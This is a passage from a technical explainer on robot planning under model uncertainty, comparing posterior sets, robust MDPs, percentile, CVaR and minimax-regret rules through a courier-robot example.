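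A planner can build its set from a confidence bound, which limits how far observed frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities. Petrik and Russell give a common version based on Hoeffding's inequality. For each state and action, the set contains every distribution p whose distance from the observed frequencies p̄ satisfies

‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) · ln(S·A·2^S / δ) ).

The bound does not require a prior. The distance on the left is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. On the right, n is the number of times that action appears in the data for that state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the true model falls outside the set for at least one state and action.

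In the case with counts of 3, 2 and 5, setting δ to 0.1 gives a radius of 1.05. The set then contains the distribution (0.8, 0.2, 0), which gives the third state zero probability even though it occurred in five of the ten observations.

A set built from the posterior can be much smaller. The planner centers the set on the posterior mean and uses the smallest radius that leaves out at most δ/(S·A) of the posterior probability. In the same case, that radius is about 0.6, and the third state's probability can't fall below about 0.16.

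The two methods give very different upper limits on the courier's crash rate. With one uncertain action, two outcomes and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound allows a crash rate of up to 4.7%, which would make the short route worth −37. Under the flat-prior posterior, the crash rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, which would make the route worth at least 7. Lowering the upper limit to the break-even rate of 0.2% would take about 1,500 crash-free trips with the posterior and nearly 550,000 with the Hoeffding bound.

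Most of this gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not the prior, since an exact binomial confidence limit also comes out at about 0.3% without using a prior. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it doesn't account for how little a rate near zero varies from sample to sample. An auditor who finds an implausibly large set should therefore try a tighter bound before looking for a prior.

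### Why a set needn't contain the true model

Petrik and Russell point out that even the posterior set guarantees more than a planner needs. A set that contains the true model with 95% probability gives a valid lower limit on the value of every policy at once, under every possible assignment of values to the next states. The planner only needs the limit for the policy it chooses, so the set only has to contain one model that is at least as bad for that policy as the true one.

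In the courier's case, the set could contain a single model, with a crash rate of 0.003. The true rate is almost certainly not exactly 0.003, so the set almost certainly doesn't contain the true model. But the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower, so the value of 7 is still a valid 95% lower limit.

Petrik and Russell turned this into an algorithm that alternates between solving the planning problem and resizing the sets to fit the solution. They tested it on one action with five next states worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets and aiming for limits that hold 95% of the time. The limits from the Hoeffding and ordinary posterior sets never failed, so those sets were more cautious than requested. The new sets' limits failed about 5% of the time, as intended. In two larger planning problems, none of the limits failed, so even the new sets were too cautious. The posterior sets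 improved only slightly on Hoeffding's in the problem with an uninformative prior.

In their experiments, they treated any transition missing from the data as impossible, to keep the Hoeffding sets from growing too large. This shortcut is reasonable when most transitions can't happen, but it would be disastrous for the courier because it would remove the possibility of a crash from the model.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how a posterior set can be too large because its radius covers uncertainty that doesn't affect the value. In their example, an action has three outcomes with Dirichlet totals of 10, 10 and 1 and rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The split of probability between the first two outcomes is quite uncertain, and the radius has to cover that uncertainty even though their rewards are equal. The worst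 model in the set then applies the whole radius to the bad outcome, raising its probability from about 0.05 to 0.18 and cutting the value to 0.025. Taking the 20th percentile of the value directly from the posterior gives about 0.15. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17.) They also prove that posterior sets can grow with the number of states in directions that don't affect the plan, and they recommend using percentiles of the value instead of a set.

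### When the true model is outside the class

All these methods measure uncertainty within a class of models that someone chose in advance. Suppose the courier's short route is safe when dry and dangerous when icy, but all the recorded trips took place in summer and the model has no variable for the weather. After 10,000 trips without a crash, the flat-prior posterior would put the crash rate below 0.0003 with 95% probability. A confidence set would also shrink, and the members of an ensemble trained on the same records would disagree less. The data justify this growing confidence only for summer trips, but the planner would also apply it to winter trips.

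Mixing the seasons in the data would only partly help. If a fifth of the recorded trips were on ice, the estimated rate would be about right on average over trips with the same mix, but too high for every dry morning and too low for every icy one. The robot could tell these mornings apart only if its model included the weather.

Adding an "anything else" outcome to a Dirichlet posterior reserves some probability for surprises, but the planner still has to decide how bad they would be. Varying the design of an ensemble's members may make their mistakes less alike. Neither step guarantees high uncertainty where the model class is wrong, and more data from the same source can't reveal the problem. Finding it requires comparing the uncertainty measure with real failures.

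### Checking the signal against failures

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a single-author workshop paper from July, tested what happens when a planner treats disagreement as risk. A simulated robot crosses a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with a lidar that measures the distance to the nearest surface in each of 32 directions. At each step the planner compares 50 action sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost, which is mainly the predicted distance to the goal plus a weight λ times a risk penalty. Only the penalty differed between conditions. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

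| Risk penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor trained on past outcomes | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Minimum lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

AUC (area under the curve) is here the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 58% for the GPT-5.2 Codex reviewer was the same kind of measure.

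Wang's explanation is that the models disagree about where the robot will be, while collisions depend on where the obstacles are. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little data. It was low near moving obstacles, because the models could predict an obstacle's path once the lidar had picked it up. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 (0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones). A planner that avoids disagreement therefore heads for places where its predictions are reliable, some of which are narrow gaps next to obstacles. A small change of direction can also turn a near miss into a crash, while disagreement changes gradually.

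The evidence that disagreement made the robot less safe is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. If the two conditions were independent samples of 200 episodes, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 26% and 34% about 8% of the time. The episodes were matched, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but the one Wang reports compares disagreement with the trained collision predictor. Wang calls disagreement "anti-correlated with safety", but an AUC of 0.60 means that it was slightly higher before collisions. A signal can be weakly informative in the states a robot usually visits and still mislead a planner that selects for low values of it.

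The lidar penalty also had better information. It measured each planned position against the map of currently observed obstacles, and a collision is defined as being too close to an obstacle, so an AUC of 1.00 is unsurprising. The 1% collision rate is a good reason to measure the danger directly where that is possible, but the comparison isn't a fair test of two ways of representing what the model does not know. It also leaves out how often the robot reached its goal under each penalty, and Wang warns that too large a penalty keeps the robot from reaching it.

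Wang proposes testing any signal on held-out cases with known outcomes before a planner uses it. The test rejects a signal if the absolute value of its correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 or its AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement fails both criteria. Signals that pass get the smallest weight that meets the safety target, and the operator keeps monitoring their AUC in use. The test takes little effort and is clearly worth running, but the cut-offs come from a handful of signals in one environment. Because the correlation criterion uses the absolute value, a signal strongly correlated in the wrong direction would pass it, so the AUC criterion has to reject that signal.

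Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of the situation and costs jump at a boundary. Wang says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics. The study didn't test planning from camera images.

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, November 2026) found the same problem in a world model that used camera images, trained in the CARLA driving simulator. The model lost track of obstacles as it predicted the road ahead, and disagreement among its five prediction heads did not reveal the loss. Just after a camera image came in, a detector reading the model's internal state could tell scenes with obstacles from clear ones with an AUC of 0.85. After 15 imagined steps, the AUC was down to 0.71. Disagreement among the heads had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen, which is roughly chance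 level. The heads all lost the obstacle information in the same way, so their predictions still agreed. Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator and the avoidance rules that used them, the car avoided none of nine obstacles on a test route.

The result comes from one trained model on three fixed routes with stationary obstacles. The detector had learned from states just after an image, so part of its decline may come from unfamiliar inputs. The planner also gave a small bonus for disagreement, to encourage the car to gather information, rather than penalising it. The result therefore supports Wang's account of why the signal fails, but not the claim that penalising disagreement causes more crashes.

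### Using support instead

A planner can also check support, which is how well its data cover the actions it is considering. Unlike disagreement, support is a property of the data, so the planner can detect gaps in it even when the model is confidently wrong. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) combines support with measured model error in a method called CURE, for "certify, upweight, rollout, explore". CURE is designed for world models that generate a video of each action's predicted outcome.

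They start from a limit on regret, the value lost compared with the best choice. Let μ(x, a) be the true value of action a in scene x, û(x, a) the model's estimate, and π the planner's policy, with μ(x, π) and û(x, π) as its average values. The best action is a\*, and the model's error is μ − û. Adding and subtracting the model's estimates splits the regret in two:

regret = average of [error(x, a\*) − error(x, π)] + average of [û(x, a\*) − û(x, π)].

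The second part can't be positive if the planner always takes the action with the highest estimate. The first part depends on errors for the actions that the planner and the best policy would take, while the planner can measure errors only on the actions in its data. To get from one to the other, Kim and colleagues weight each action by

α_π(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x),

where π_b is the policy that produced the data. An action that the planner always takes and the data show 5% of the time has a weight of 20. The average of a product is never more than the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

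regret ≤ ε · ‖α_π\* − α_π‖ + average of [û(x, a\*) − û(x, π)].

Here π\* is the policy that always takes the best action, and ε is the root-mean-square model error on the data, after removing any error that is the same for all the actions in a scene. A shared error doesn't affect the ranking of the actions, as with the battery-life error in the robot's map.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the certificate compares the planner with each fixed action b instead:

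certificate for b = average of [û(x, π) − û(x, b)] − ε · ‖α_b − α_π‖.

The certificate is the predicted gain over b, minus a deduction for error and poor coverage. The planner passes if the certificate is above −τ for every b, where τ is the loss the operator will tolerate.

Suppose there are two actions, a default and an alternative, and the planner chooses the alternative because the model rates it 0.20 higher. If that gain and the measured error, ε = 0.02, are held fixed, the deduction depends on how much of the data the alternative makes up. At 25%, the deduction is 0.05 and the certificate is 0.15. At 5%, the deduction is 0.09 and the certificate is 0.11. At 0.5%, the deduction is 0.28 and the certificate is −0.08, so with a tolerance of zero the planner shouldn't rely on its choice.

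Kim and colleagues tested this on Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In simulation, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Picking the same share of decisions by the visual quality of the generated video was worse than picking at random, with an average regret of 0.49 for the chosen decisions and 0.26 for the others.

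Some of the certificate's success comes from distinguishing well-covered datasets from poorly covered ones. It passed 37% of decisions when a quarter of the data showed something other than the default action, and 4% when only one clip in 200 did. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.67 across all decisions, but averaged −0.40 among decisions made with the same trained model. The weaker correlation is still useful for choosing when to act, but leaves plenty of room for error.

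When the certificate fails, the full method can also collect new data for poorly covered actions, retrain the model with more weight on rare actions, or simulate each action more often. The fairest comparison is with pessimistic rules, which score each action by a low estimate of its value. The table gives average regret over four tasks.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
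| Worst simulated outcome, one model | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE, 4 simulations per action | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| CURE, 16 simulations per action | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

The full version of CURE has 10% to 25% less regret than the best pessimistic rule, which uses a lower bound from ten models. But the pessimistic rules used only four simulations per action. When CURE also uses four, its regret is 10% lower at low support, 19% lower at partial support and 5% lower at high support, where the two results are nearly within each other's margins of error. The ten-model rule also requires training ten models, so neither comparison is quite even. Kim and colleagues note that the approaches can be combined, since a pessimistic rule changes how the planner decides and CURE mostly changes the model and its data.

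Kim and colleagues compared support with model uncertainty more directly. They started with low support and a regret of 0.73, added 300 new clips, and retrained the model. Regret fell to 0.38 when they collected the clips where the model was most uncertain, and to 0.29 when they collected them where support was missing. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did almost as well, at 0.31, because nearly every action was short of data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, averaging a support score with disagreement also ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

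Support can mislead too, because it depends on which variables the records include. The courier's 1,000 summer trips look like excellent coverage of the short route until someone adds the weather. The certificate also assumes that new scenes resemble the old ones. If an action is missing from the data, the weight has no finite value, so the certificate can't be used to approve a plan that includes the action or to show that the planner should have used it.

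### Choosing and checking a representation

Someone setting up or auditing a planner could work through these steps:

1. List the failures that matter, then check that the model can express each one. Add the missing outcomes and any conditions, such as ice, that will change between the data and the real use.
2. Use counts and a Dirichlet posterior if the states are few enough to list. For images and other continuous states, use an ensemble together with a support score. Build an uncertainty set if nobody can defend a prior or someone needs a guarantee, and check that its extreme members are believable.
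3. Look for a direct measurement of the danger, such as distance to an obstacle. If there is one, give it to the planner as well.
4. Test each signal on held-out cases with known outcomes, and calculate its AUC for the failures in step 1. Include runs in which the planner is already using the signal, because it will visit different states.
5. Count the failures behind the result. With 20 failures and 200 successes, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be chance.

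The courier's engineers would get stuck at step 4, because they have no crashes to test against. They could use emergency stops and near misses instead, if they have reason to think these have the same causes as crashes. Otherwise they could put a loose drain cover on a test track and see whether the signal rises before the robot reaches it.

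## Choosing between the average, the worst case and rules in between

The courier's engineers have a posterior for the short route's crash rate, based on a flat prior and 1,000 clean trips. They also consider any rate from 0 to 0.003 possible. The robot still needs a decision rule to choose a route, and the common rules lead to different choices.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
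| Posterior average | 9.0 | 8 | short |
| Value reached with 95% probability | 7.0 | 8 | long |
| Mean of the worst 5% of the posterior | 6.0 | 8 | long |
| Worst case in the range | 7.0 | 8 | long |
| Half average, half worst case | 8.0 | 8 | nearly tied |
| Greatest regret in the range | 1 | 2 | short |

Higher is better in every row except the last, where lower is better. Taking the long route is a hedge of about 1 per trip, whichever rule leads to it.

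The rules based on the posterior all end up choosing the short route as clean trips accumulate. A robot using the average switches after about 500 clean trips, one using the 95% value after about 1,500, and one using the mean of the worst 5% after about 2,000. A robot using the worst case switches only when someone narrows the range.

### The posterior average, with and without learning

The average rule chooses the policy π that maximises

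E[V_T(π)], with the transition model T drawn from the posterior.

A planner can estimate this by drawing several hundred models from the posterior, computing the policy's value in each one and taking the mean. This takes little computation for one policy but far more for a search over all of them, since there are A^S ways to assign one of A actions to each of S states. A common shortcut is to plan with the posterior mean of T. This is exact for a single trip but can be wrong when one unknown rate governs several steps, as in the ten-step plan.

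Both versions assume that the planner won't learn anything on the way. A Bayes-adaptive planner drops that assumption by treating its belief b, the current posterior, as part of the state:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T_b(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′) ].

Here T_b is the average transition model under b, and b′ is the belief after the planner sees the move to s′. An action can therefore gain value from the information it would reveal.

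Suppose a new depot has no records, and its engineers think the short route is equally likely to have a crash rate of 0 or 0.01. The mean is 0.005, so the short route is worth only 5 on the next trip. A robot that looks one trip ahead takes the long route, learns nothing about the short one, and so never switches. Over 1,000 trips it earns 8,000.

Suppose the robot takes the short route until the first crash, and the long route after that. If the short route is safe, the robot earns 10,000. If not, the first crash comes after about 100 trips, which earn nothing on balance, and the remaining 900 trips earn 8 each, for a total of 7,200. The average is 8,600, which is 600 more than the 8,000 it would earn by always taking the long route. With fewer than about 390 trips to go, the short route wouldn't be worth trying.

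The computation this requires grows very quickly with the number of steps. The courier can summarise its belief in two counts, but with ten states and two actions, 20 steps can unfold in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) describe a practical approximation from earlier work, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*. The planner simulates many possible futures from its current state, drawing one model from its belief at the start of each simulation, and concentrates on the branches that look promising.

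### The worst case

A robust planner chooses the policy with the highest value in the worst model of an uncertainty set U:

maximise over π the minimum over T in U of V_T(π).

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed this into the robust Markov decision process. If each state and action has its own set U(s, a), the best worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

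V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over T in U(s, a) of Σ T(s′) · V(s′) ].

The standard algorithm, robust value iteration, starts with a guess for every V(s), finds the worst distribution for each state and action, takes the best action against those distributions, and repeats until the values converge.

For some sets of distributions, finding the worst one takes little more than sorting the outcomes by value. Suppose an action leads to a delivery worth 10 with probability 0.90, a delay worth 4 with probability 0.08 and a stuck robot worth −20 with probability 0.02. The nominal average is 8.92. If up to 0.05 of the probability may be misplaced, moving all of it from the best outcome to the worst gives the worst distribution, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07 and an average of 7.42.

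Planning for the worst case can take little extra computation. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) uses sets of transition probabilities bounded by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Its method has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary value iteration. For a broader class of sets, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports algorithms that are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

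Robust value iteration has to visit every state, which is impossible for a robot with a continuous state. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that instead searches forward from the current state. It samples next states from the nominal model and in effect replaces the best fraction ρ of them with a failure state worth zero. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

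The guarantee for Shazman and colleagues' planner is mostly of theoretical interest. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, no value can exceed 10. To keep the error below 0.3, the published formula then requires a search 22 steps deep with about 1.6 billion samples per action at every node. Even so, in their tests on two benchmark problems with a wrong model, the planner had far fewer catastrophic failures and higher returns than the non-robust version.

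The worst-case rule doesn't weight models by their probability, so a very unlikely model counts as much as a likely one. Rigter calls this its main shortcoming, since the planner may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one. The rule also averages over chance within each model, so it doesn't protect against bad luck on a single run. Rigter considers the rule a natural choice for a policy that will run many times.

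### How rectangularity exaggerates danger

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst model separately for each state and action. Treating them separately is called the rectangularity assumption, and it made the drone's planner allow for a headwind in both directions.

Suppose a robot pushes a box up a ramp and then slides it into place on the same kind of floor. A rough floor helps on the ramp and hinders the slide. The robot succeeds with probability q on the ramp and 1.8 − q on the slide, and all it knows is that q lies between 0.8 and 1.0. The probability that both steps succeed is

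q · (1.8 − q),

which is 0.80 at either end of the range and 0.81 in the middle. The true worst case is therefore 0.80. A rectangular set lets q be 0.8 on the ramp and 1.0 on the slide, so both steps succeed with probability 0.8 and the worst case is 0.64. For five boxes in a row, the true worst case is 0.80⁵ = 0.33 and the rectangular one is 0.64⁵ = 0.11.

Suppose moving all five boxes earns 10 and the alternative is a certain 2. A planner with a rectangular set values the job at 1.1 and turns it down, even though the job is worth at least 3.3 for every possible q. The planner has therefore rejected an option that is better in every model the engineers believe in. Using a rectangular set that contains every original model can lead the planner to underestimate the plan's worst-case value, but never to overestimate it.

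The exaggeration can be large even if the steps are independent. If each of the ten success rates were drawn independently and uniformly from 0.8 to 1.0, the chance that all ten fell below 0.82 would be one in ten billion.

Algorithms need the assumption because they work on one state at a time. When value iteration updates the ramp state, it uses the value of getting to the slide, which doesn't include a record of the q that produced it. It finds the worst q separately for each state, 0.8 for the ramp and 1.0 for the slide, but no single floor has both. The equation gives the true worst case only if one model in the set is the worst at every state.

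Without any such structure, the problem is much harder. Ho and colleagues note that finding the worst model is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The best policy may also have to remember the past and choose some actions at random. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that only rectangular sets work with the state-by-state method whatever the rewards are.

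### Weaker assumptions

Researchers have tried several ways of allowing some links between the unknowns. The mildest is s-rectangularity, which keeps different states independent but lets the actions within a state share an unknown. For example, at a fork, going left might reach the goal with probability p and going right with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the set of possible models leaves out this link, both actions can have a success rate of 0.1, so the planner can guarantee only 0.1. With the link included, the planner can toss a coin to choose a direction and succeed with probability 0.5 whatever p is. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), use a similar example.

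The coin helps only if the worst-case p cannot depend on how the coin lands. Suilen and colleagues point out that this assumption is often left implicit. It is reasonable for a fixed but unknown road, and less so for a human opponent. s-rectangularity still doesn't link the errors for the ramp and the slide, because they are different states.

"Lightning does not strike twice" sets limit how many states can depart from the nominal model. Suppose each of the ten steps has a nominal success rate of 0.9, and at most two can fall to 0.8. The worst case is then 0.9⁸ × 0.8² = 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the rectangular set, where all ten can fall. The planner has to justify the limit of two, which would be wrong if a slippery floor affected every ramp. A related assumption, k-rectangularity, also links the transition probabilities of different states. In finite-horizon problems, the planner can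 track these links by adding information to the state.

In a factor model, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions that vary independently, an assumption called r-rectangularity. For example, one underlying distribution might describe how patients' health changes and affect several states. If rewards don't depend on the next state, state-by-state planning also works.

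However, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that in such cases there is a rectangular set that gives every policy the same worst-case value. A factor model may describe the uncertainty more accurately, but if the planner can solve it with the state-by-state method, the answer is just as cautious as the one from the equivalent rectangular set. The planner needs a different method to reduce its caution based on the fact that the ramp and the slide share a floor.

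With only a few shared unknowns, the simplest method is to test the plan on a grid of their possible values. The box-moving robot could evaluate its plan at 21 values of q and take the lowest result. This takes almost no time and gives the right answer, 0.33. With ten shared unknowns, a grid with 21 values for each would have about 17 trillion points. A planner could instead sample complete models from the posterior, which preserves the links between states but may miss the worst combination.

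### Percentiles of the posterior

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed a rule between the average and the worst case. The planner looks for the policy π and the largest number y such that

P(V_T(π) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε, with T drawn from the posterior.

With ε = 0.05, the planner maximises y, the value it will reach in all but the worst 5% of models. For the courier's short route, y is 7.0. This value is easy to explain to an auditor because it is also a lower limit on performance, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out.

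A percentile does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Suppose the engineers are 96% sure that a route has no hazard, but think there is a 4% chance of an open manhole that would wreck half the robots. The 95% value of the route is the full 10, so a planner using the percentile rule takes it. But the mean crash rate is 0.02, which makes the route worth −10 on average. People adopt the percentile rule for extra caution, but here it is less cautious than the average.

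Percentiles also don't add up from one step to the next. Say a plan has two legs, each with an independent 4% chance of a hidden fault that causes a loss of 100. Each leg's 95th-percentile loss is zero. But the chance of at least one fault is 7.8%, so the whole plan's 95th-percentile loss is 100, which an algorithm that added the two legs' percentiles would miss. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) finds the same obstacle for percentiles of outcomes, where the risk comes from chance instead of model error, and replaces the usual step-by-step method with two nested optimisations.

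Finding the best policy under Delage and Mannor's rule is NP-hard in general. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes their approximation, which adjusts the value of the average model for the posterior's spread. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(εN\*), where N\* measures the amount of data. Moving from the worst 5% (ε = 0.05) to the worst 1% (ε = 0.01) therefore takes about five times as much data for the same accuracy.

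Two other approaches are common. One builds an uncertainty set that holds 95% of the posterior and solves the robust problem. This is fast, but Petrik and Russel's experiments showed that it is usually too cautious. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) takes the other approach, which finds a policy for a chosen percentile using mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. The solving time can grow exponentially. When the required probability is 100%, the percentile rule becomes the worst-case rule.

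### The mean of the worst models

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean value over the worst share α of the models, so it takes account of the values beyond the percentile. With α = 0.05, it is 6.0 for the courier's short route and −390 for the route that might have a manhole.

For a finite list of models with beliefs b(i) and values V_i(π), it can be written as

CVaR = min over b′ of Σ b′(i) · V_i(π), where 0 ≤ b′(i) ≤ b(i)/α and the b′(i) add up to 1.

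The planner shifts as much probability as it can toward the models in which a plan does worst, without making any model more than 1/α times as likely as it originally believed, and then averages the plan's results. With α = 1 this gives the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it gives the worst case among the listed models.

CVaR distinguishes the settled depot, where the crash rate is exactly 0.001, from the drain-cover depot, where the rate has a 40% chance of being 0.0025. The short route's average value is 9 at both. At the settled depot, its CVaR is also 9 for every α, because there is only one model. At the drain-cover depot, setting α = 0.5 doubles the probability of a loose cover used in the calculation to 80%, which lowers the short route's value to 8, the same as the long route's. With any smaller α, the robot takes the long route.

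Sharma and colleagues turn this into a game between the planner and an adversary that chooses the distorted belief. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the current policy in each model to estimate its value there.
2. Find the distorted belief that is worst for that policy, by linear programming.
3. Improve the policy against the distorted belief with tree search.

The algorithm averages each side's choices over the rounds. One version provably converges to the best policy, and a faster version without that guarantee did about as well in experiments. The second step needs a finite list of models, so a planner with a continuous posterior has to sample models from that posterior, and a small sample may contain few of the bad models that determine the answer.

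Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return instead of the average return in each model. Their planner avoids bad luck as well as bad models. At the settled depot, the worst 5% of single trips consists of a 0.1% chance of losing 990 and a 4.9% chance of earning 10, so the mean is

(0.001 × (−990) + 0.049 × 10) / 0.05 = −10.

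This planner takes the long route even though it knows the crash rate exactly. That may be what the operator wants, but an auditor shouldn't count the loss as a hedge against model error, since there is no model error here. The method also takes a lot of computation. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, and it gives only an approximate answer.

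A planner that uses CVaR over models becomes less cautious as data accumulate. After 10,000 clean trips, the courier's short route has an average value of 9.9 and a CVaR of 9.6, so the gap has fallen from 3.0 to 0.3. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, when the planner applies CVaR at each step, the CVaR-based value converges to the ordinary value in general Markov decision processes.

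### Mixing the average and the worst case

A planner can also take a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) · (posterior average) + λ · (worst case in the set).

For the courier, this is 9 − 2λ on the short route, so the robot switches to the long route when λ exceeds 0.5. If the engineers widened the range to include a crash rate of 0.01, the short route's worst case would fall to 0 and the robot would switch at λ = 0.11. A value of λ therefore means little until the engineers have fixed the range of crash rates.

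This rule is also equivalent to distorting the belief, because the adversary can move a share λ of the probability onto the worst model. A planner with a finite list of models can therefore use Sharma and colleagues' algorithm with a similar amount of computation.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) generalises this to several nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose the engineers believe that the crash rate is below 0.0007 with at least 50% probability, below 0.003 with at least 95%, and certainly below 0.01. The worst distribution that fits these beliefs puts 50% on 0.0007, 45% on 0.003 and 5% on 0.01. Its mean is 0.0022, which makes the short route worth 7.8, so the robot takes the long route. The method is useful when engineers can defend a few confidence levels but not a whole posterior. With suitable rectangular sets, the problem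 reduces to an ordinary robust one.

### Minimax regret

The worst-case rule judges a plan by its value in the worst model, even if every other plan would do badly there too. Minimax regret compares it with what was achievable. The planner chooses the policy that minimises

max over T in U of [ V\*_T − V_T(π) ],

where V\*_T is the best value any policy could reach if T were known.

If the courier takes the short route and the crash rate is 0.003, it earns 7 when it could have earned 8, so its regret is 1. If it takes the long route and the crash rate is zero, it earns 8 when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 2. To minimize its greatest regret, the courier therefore takes the short route. Choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of taking the short route, would reduce its greatest expected regret from 1 to 0.67.

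The result still depends on the ends of the range. If the highest possible crash rate is above 0.004, the short route's greatest regret exceeds 2 and the robot takes the long route. Under the worst-case rule, the robot takes the long route if the highest rate is above 0.002.

An option the planner never uses can also change its choice. Suppose the city offers to pay for inspection runs on the short route, at 4 per run if the crash rate is zero, rising to 9.5 if it is 0.003. The greatest regret of an inspection run is 6, so the robot won't choose it. But the short route's greatest regret is now 2.5, while the long route's is still 2, so the robot switches from the short route to the long one.

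Regret is harder to compute than the worst case. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best single policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of models. Its exact algorithm, KAPS, gradually restricts which actions a policy may take and discards any group of policies whose lowest possible regret is no better than the lowest regret found so far. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) offers a faster approximation. Rigter's thesis withdraws an earlier claim that this method is exact under certain assumptions.

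The calculation stays hard this time even when the set of models is rectangular, because the two values in the formula must come from the same model. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that for such a set, even checking the regret of one given policy is intractable in the worst case.

They also give an example that should worry anyone who checks only the extreme models. A robot fails at a task with probability x, and one policy tries again after a failure while another gives up. If x is 0 there is nothing to retry, and if x is 1 retrying is useless, so the policies are equally good at both ends of the range. Between them, the policy that gives up loses up to 0.07, with the greatest loss at x = 0.54. (Success is worth 2 in this example, and each step halves the value of later rewards.)

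Operators can reduce regret by preparing several policies and choosing among them later. In another example from Engelen and colleagues, a machine has an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. The greatest regret is 1/4 with one calibration setting, 1/16 with a set of three, and 1/64 with a set of five. Lutz and colleagues found that going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on all their benchmarks, often to nearly zero.

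These figures assume that the operator uses the best policy in the set. This is plausible for Lutz and colleagues' rescue team, which surveys the area before it sets out. The courier could prepare both routes and have a calculated regret of zero, but it would need hundreds of trips to tell a crash rate of 0 from one of 0.003.

### What each rule requires, protects against and ignores

| Rule | Requires | Protects against | Ignores |
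|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | A posterior | Errors in the nominal model, in proportion to their probability and cost | The spread of values across models |
| Bayes-adaptive average | A posterior and a way to update it during the plan | The same, plus missed chances to learn | The spread of values, and errors in the prior |
| Worst case | An uncertainty set, usually rectangular | Every model in the set | How likely each model is, and gains elsewhere |
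| Percentile | A posterior and a probability level | Low values in all but the worst share of models | How bad the remaining models are |
| CVaR over models | A posterior and a share α | Low average value across the worst models | Bad luck within a model, and differences among the better models |
| CVaR of the total return | A posterior and a share α | Bad models and bad luck together | Which of the two caused a loss, and differences among the better outcomes |
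| Weighted mixture | A posterior, a set and a weight λ | The worst model, to a degree set by λ | How likely the worst model is |
| Minimax regret | A set and the best value in each model | Falling far short of what was achievable | How likely each model is, and losses that no policy could avoid |

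## Arguments for and against hedging beyond the Bayesian average

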